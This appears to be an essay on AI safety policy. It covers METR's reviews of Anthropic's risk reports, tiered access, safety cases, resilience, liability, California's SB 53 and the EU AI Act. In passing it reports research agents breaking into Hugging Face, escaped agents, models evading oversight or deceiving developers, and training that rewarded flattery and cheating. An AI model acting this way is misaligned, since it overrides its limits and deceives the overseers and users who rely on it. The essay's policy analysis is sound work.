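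In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly designed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

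METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, and published its original review beside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed. This is useful because a company that can quietly correct its report before publication might otherwise appear to have been right all along. But the correction applied only to the report, and METR had no power to make Anthropic do anything about the model.

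The point about acceleration came up again in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic itself sets this threshold and decides what to do when a model crosses it. If Anthropic disagrees with METR, it can carry on, and METR can tell the public that it has.

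## What a fuller account of safe AI would include

METR can examine how Anthropic tests and monitors its models, but others have to repair a hospital's software and compensate a customer whom a chatbot has harmed. A fuller account of safe AI would identify who does each of these jobs, as well as who may use a model.

The table divides a fuller account of safe AI into seven parts. The measures in the fourth column are suggestions, because few companies or governments publish these figures.

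| Part | What it protects against | Who is responsible | A possible measure of success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who uses a model | Criminals, spies and terrorists using it | The developer, within rules set by governments | How many testers posing as attackers get through | Honest users lose access or privacy |
| Conduct in training and internal use | Models that escape tests or defy their developer | The developer's managers | Time from the first alarm to a halt | Slower research |
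| Product safety | Harm to customers | The company selling the product | Rates of harm in real use, compared with an earlier version | More testing, and sometimes a less popular product |
| Outside checking and incident reporting | False or mistaken assurances | Evaluators and regulators | Faults that outsiders find and the company had missed | Staff time, and more people who know secrets |
| Society's ability to withstand attacks | Attacks that get through, whatever model the attacker used | Governments, software makers and DNA suppliers | Share of users with repaired software | Public money |
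| Liability | Companies leaving victims to bear the cost | Legislatures and courts | Whether victims receive payment and products change | Legal fees, and useful products that companies withhold |
| A fair say in who holds power | A few companies or governments deciding for everyone | Legislatures and competition authorities | Whether people can challenge a decision that affects them | Slower decisions |

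### Safety of the model and safety in use

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two approaches to safety. AI developers mostly take the "upstream" approach, asking what a model could do in any setting, while engineers who work on aircraft or medical devices take the "downstream" approach and ask whether a machine is safe in a particular setting.

Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on how hard it can push. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable the robot before working on it. Nobody could tell which protection mattered more by examining the robot alone.

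Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about misuse, but they would move most of the defences outside the model, while McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two approaches. For instance, a developer may know that its model does worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. If it tells a company building self-driving cars, the company can ask whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs.

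Safety engineers also try to ensure that no single fault can cause an accident. By that standard, restricting access is a poor plan on its own, because one stolen key can defeat it. Extra safeguards help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of relying on one AI system to check another, because two models trained on the same data probably have similar weaknesses. In an extreme example, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to review a risk report about Mythos 5.

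### Grading access

Access control can be more precise than a choice between open and closed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

1. **Learning:** models of deliberately limited ability, which anyone may download and use anonymously.
2. **Exploration:** stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as ability rises.
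3. **Frontier:** the most capable models, which only vetted organisations may use, with a record of every use and no public download.

A regulator would judge each model in four ways: by its capability (C), by how independently it acts (A), by how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it (D), and by its declared purpose and safety record (S). Each judgement points to a tier, and the model goes into the highest:

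T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A tutoring program for schools would seem to belong in tier 1. But if it can also work for long periods without supervision and take actions on other people's computers, it goes into tier 3, so a developer can't get easier terms by describing a powerful agent as educational.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) are more willing to let copies leave the developer. They suggest that credentialed researchers could download some frontier models under security conditions, as researchers do with UK Biobank health data. Other people could experiment in a sandbox without receiving the weights. This would preserve more of the scientific value of open models, but each download creates another copy that somebody could leak.

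Setting the thresholds is the hardest part, and neither proposal does it. Toh and Jain's mathematics shows only that access should narrow as capability, independence and possible harm increase. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the lack of common standards with two models. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so both companies may have judged correctly, but there was no common test to check this.

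Toh and Jain concede that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers would publish anyway. They also propose a limit on how capable any model may become, because access rules alone would permit "controlled access to systems that nobody should be operating". Even with access rules and a capability limit, a developer could run its own tests carelessly. OpenAI's prototype had only a few approved users when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

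### Making a developer justify its confidence

Aviation and other industries use a document called a safety case to deal with this. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments that researchers have proposed for advanced AI:

- **Inability:** the model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm.
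- **Control:** it could cause harm, but existing measures would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, mainly on the grounds that its AI was not capable enough to cause serious harm. A developer that relies on this argument needs evidence for a different safety argument before it trains a much more capable model. To show that it can control such a model, it could plant simulated misbehaviour in its internal records and measure how much its monitors catch.

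McDermid and colleagues like the idea of giving a regulator two documents, a safety case from the developer and a "risk case" from a team trying to prove the developer wrong. This would be better than a single report that the developer writes and edits, but it would be expensive because the regulator would need staff who could judge between the two.

For products, much of the expertise already exists. A maritime agency knows what makes a voyage planner dangerous, though it lacks the powers and staff to assess AI in general. McDermid and colleagues would let such agencies regulate AI in their own fields. A national AI regulator would advise them and handle both direct uses of general models and risks that cross fields, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. If a company never sold its chatbot as a medical product but people consulted it about an illness, it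 could still be covered by neither the medical regulator nor the national one, so a government would have to say which was in charge.

### Withstanding attacks

Some attackers will get past a model's safeguards or use a model that has none. Bengio and colleagues use the term "societal resilience" for a society's ability to resist such shocks, absorb them, recover and adapt. Against a biological attack, these four stages would involve different people:

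- **Resist:** companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who is asking.
- **Absorb:** health services detect an outbreak early, trace contacts and impose quarantines.
- **Recover:** governments distribute vaccines, antibiotics and equipment from stockpiles.
- **Adapt:** countries strengthen their common rules on biosecurity.

The equivalent measures against hacking include extra login checks, systems that isolate infected parts of a network, offline backups, and incident reports that help others prepare.

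DNA screening doesn't depend on which model an attacker used, but it fails if the attacker finds one supplier that doesn't screen. A government could check for such gaps by placing disguised orders for harmless fragments of dangerous sequences and counting how many suppliers fill them.

A weakness in one part of a system can also cancel out strengths elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a software patch doesn't protect a hospital that has no time to install it.

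Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against threats involving AI. Research to strengthen defences may also help attackers, and they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology. These are reasons to test the measures before relying on them, but weaker reasons to delay simple precautions such as offline backups, which also protect against ordinary criminals.

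Funding for AI resilience has been small compared with spending on AI itself. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. Everybody benefits from early detection of a disease, whether or not they paid for it, so companies have little reason to fund it on their own.

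### Who pays for harm, and who decides

Liability gives developers a stronger reason to prevent harm, because they must pay for the harm their models do. Insurers may also charge a developer more if its precautions are poor. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to one product and its maker can afford the damages. It works less well with an open model that somebody else has modified. It is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company that would go bankrupt over a billion dollars of damage has no more to lose financially from a trillion.

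Compensating people afterwards also doesn't give them the say they wanted beforehand. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe three kinds of power that their field often treats as one. The first is the power to define what counts as "open". The second is control over what developers actually release, and over the computers and software needed to use it. The third is the power to build particular values into a model, as when DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square.

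Publishing weights lets other people change a model's values, but it transfers little of the other two kinds of power.

Smith and colleagues held a workshop at which people from several sectors imagined desirable futures for AI and then planned how to reach them. The participants disagreed about four things when they turned their hopes into plans:

- whether openness is good in itself or a means to something else
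- whether to release more or to help more people use what is already available
- whether openness should be mandatory or depend on conditions
- whether it is enough without good governance

A workshop can't establish what the public wants, but these disagreements suggest that neither "open" nor "closed" is a complete answer. A right of appeal would be a practical start. For example, a hospital that a developer had excluded from a programme like Glasswing could ask an independent body to review the decision, and would receive reasons. Appeals would take time, which could matter when the hospital has software flaws to fix.

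### What California requires

California's main law on frontier AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, including how far outside evaluators took part
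- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

These duties apply to open and closed models because "deploying" a model under SB 53 includes both selling access to it and publishing its weights. The law has few rules about access. A developer must disclose any general restrictions on use and describe how it protects unreleased weights, but it still chooses its own customers.

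SB 53 addresses internal use better than an access rule does, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. But developers' summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, and the public has no right to request them. The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company can comply by following a weak one.

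California's reporting thresholds also exclude many of the near misses from which a regulator could learn most. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the state did not consider the Hugging Face breach serious enough to require a report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The category for catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can count without any injury, but only if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

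The limits of California's AI safety law come partly from late amendments. A committee analysis for the California Assembly in September 2025 lists amendments that limited some types of incident to those causing actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as large, though a company can incur more than one penalty.

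The whistleblower protections cover safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but they do not cover reports to outside evaluators. An employee fired for telling METR too much could therefore get little help from this part of the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach of SB 53, which lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about their models, and lets the government check their claims. The evidence this produces can then inform stricter rules. The report also argues that California needs more capable evaluators, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but these recommendations would mean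 more scrutiny of both companies.

### Changes in 2026, and the European rules

New York and Illinois now have similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, after the incidents with escaped agents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards would be a bigger change than more reporting, since companies could no longer decide for themselves what counts as adequate.

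The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but these duties still apply if they are classified as posing systemic risk.

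A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues expected full enforcement from mid-2026. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code sets out the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models, but for open models it puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. They still fear a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones face very little.

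The European rules are weaker on internal use. The Act mainly regulates companies that put models on the European market, so it is unclear what duties a developer has to the public while a prototype remains inside the company. California more explicitly requires developers to report on internal risks.

### A new model that is good at hacking

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find unknown software flaws and turn them into attacks. The developer could rely on restricting access or use all seven parts.

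| Stage | Restricting access only | Using all the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A few staff may use the model | The developer also isolates and monitors the tests, and staff on call must stop them if a model leaves its sandbox |
| Release | Vetted customers get the model | Outsiders first examine the model and the test records, the developer tries it on realistic customer systems, and excluded organisations can appeal |
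| First months | The developer bans customers who misuse it | Defenders also get money and staff to write and install patches |
| An attack succeeds | The developer closes the account | It also warns likely victims and reports the attack, and victims can seek compensation |
| A rival publishes a similar model | Attackers no longer need the developer's permission | Patches, backups and emergency plans still work |

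The narrow plan is useful in the middle of this sequence, when it would keep the model from most criminals for several months. It does little at the beginning, when the developer's own agents may be the attackers, and nothing at the end.

The two plans also differ in how many flaws get fixed during the delay. Suppose the model finds 1,000 serious flaws, defenders can fix 100 a month, and an equivalent open model appears after five months. Defenders would have fixed 500 by then. Doubling the delay would let them fix all 1,000, and so would doubling the number they can fix each month. A developer has little power over how soon its rivals catch up, but money and staff can speed up repairs. The faster rate would also help with the next model.

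Real repairs are less tidy than this, since some flaws matter much more than others. The fuller plan also has drawbacks. An outside review might delay the release by weeks, leaving defenders without the model during that time. Evaluators and extra partners would also give a thief more people to target. If a developer believed a rival was about to publish an equivalent model, it might reasonably shorten the review and send its own model to defenders first.

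### Does a broad account delay what matters most?

Many people who worry about engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI would object that this list is too broad. If safety includes patching, lawsuits, chatbots' manners and the distribution of power, then "safe" means little more than "good", and the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. Such a definition would also let a company hide a grave failure behind good results elsewhere.

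Regulators also have limited attention and expertise. If a regulator's 20 specialists spend their time on chatbots that flatter users, they have less time to inspect a laboratory's containment. Broad laws take longer to write and attract more opponents, while models improve within months. If an early mistake could be irreversible, a narrow rule this year may save more lives than a complete one in five years.

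Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in their 2025 report. After extensive consultation, they narrowed the 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought rigorous analysis would be especially valuable there because so much was uncertain.

The objection is right about priorities, but it doesn't defeat the broad account, which can include a duty without giving it the same weight as every other. Safety engineers already demand more rigorous design and stronger evidence for components whose failure would be worse. An aircraft needs both sound engines and sound seats, but engineers need not divide their time equally between them.

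Duties concerning AI can be ranked in the same way, by how likely a failure is, how many people it would hurt and whether anyone could undo it. Securing the tests of a model that might help start a pandemic would rank well above making a chatbot less flattering. Some duties should also be conditions, so that a developer whose model fails a test for biological weapons cannot make up for it with a generous compensation fund.

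Many of the duties also fall to different people. DNA suppliers can screen orders without taking time from the engineers who guard sandboxes, and courts can hear families' lawsuits without taking time from laboratory inspectors. A government has to choose between measures when they need the same specialists or the same budget. It can still pass one narrow law at a time. SB 53, for example, deals mainly with catastrophic risk and leaves most harm to customers to other laws. This division is sensible as long as nobody treats compliance with SB 53 as proof that a product is safe.

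One danger of dividing up the work is that the groups may not engage with each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers from two research communities that compete for attention and funding. "AI safety" researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from more capable systems, while "AI ethics" researchers have concentrated on injustice and present harms. Both are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as not engaging with the other side. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two communities while being frank about their differences.

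The 95.4 per cent figure probably overstates the hostility. A language model assigned the scores, and a paper could score low because it dealt with a narrow technical question. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are right to warn about having one group handle fairness and another handle alignment, because both groups may neglect a problem they share. For example, OpenAI's training rewarded both flattery by ChatGPT and cheating by the company's research agents. A regulator that assigns those two harms to separate offices should make sure that both see the training records.
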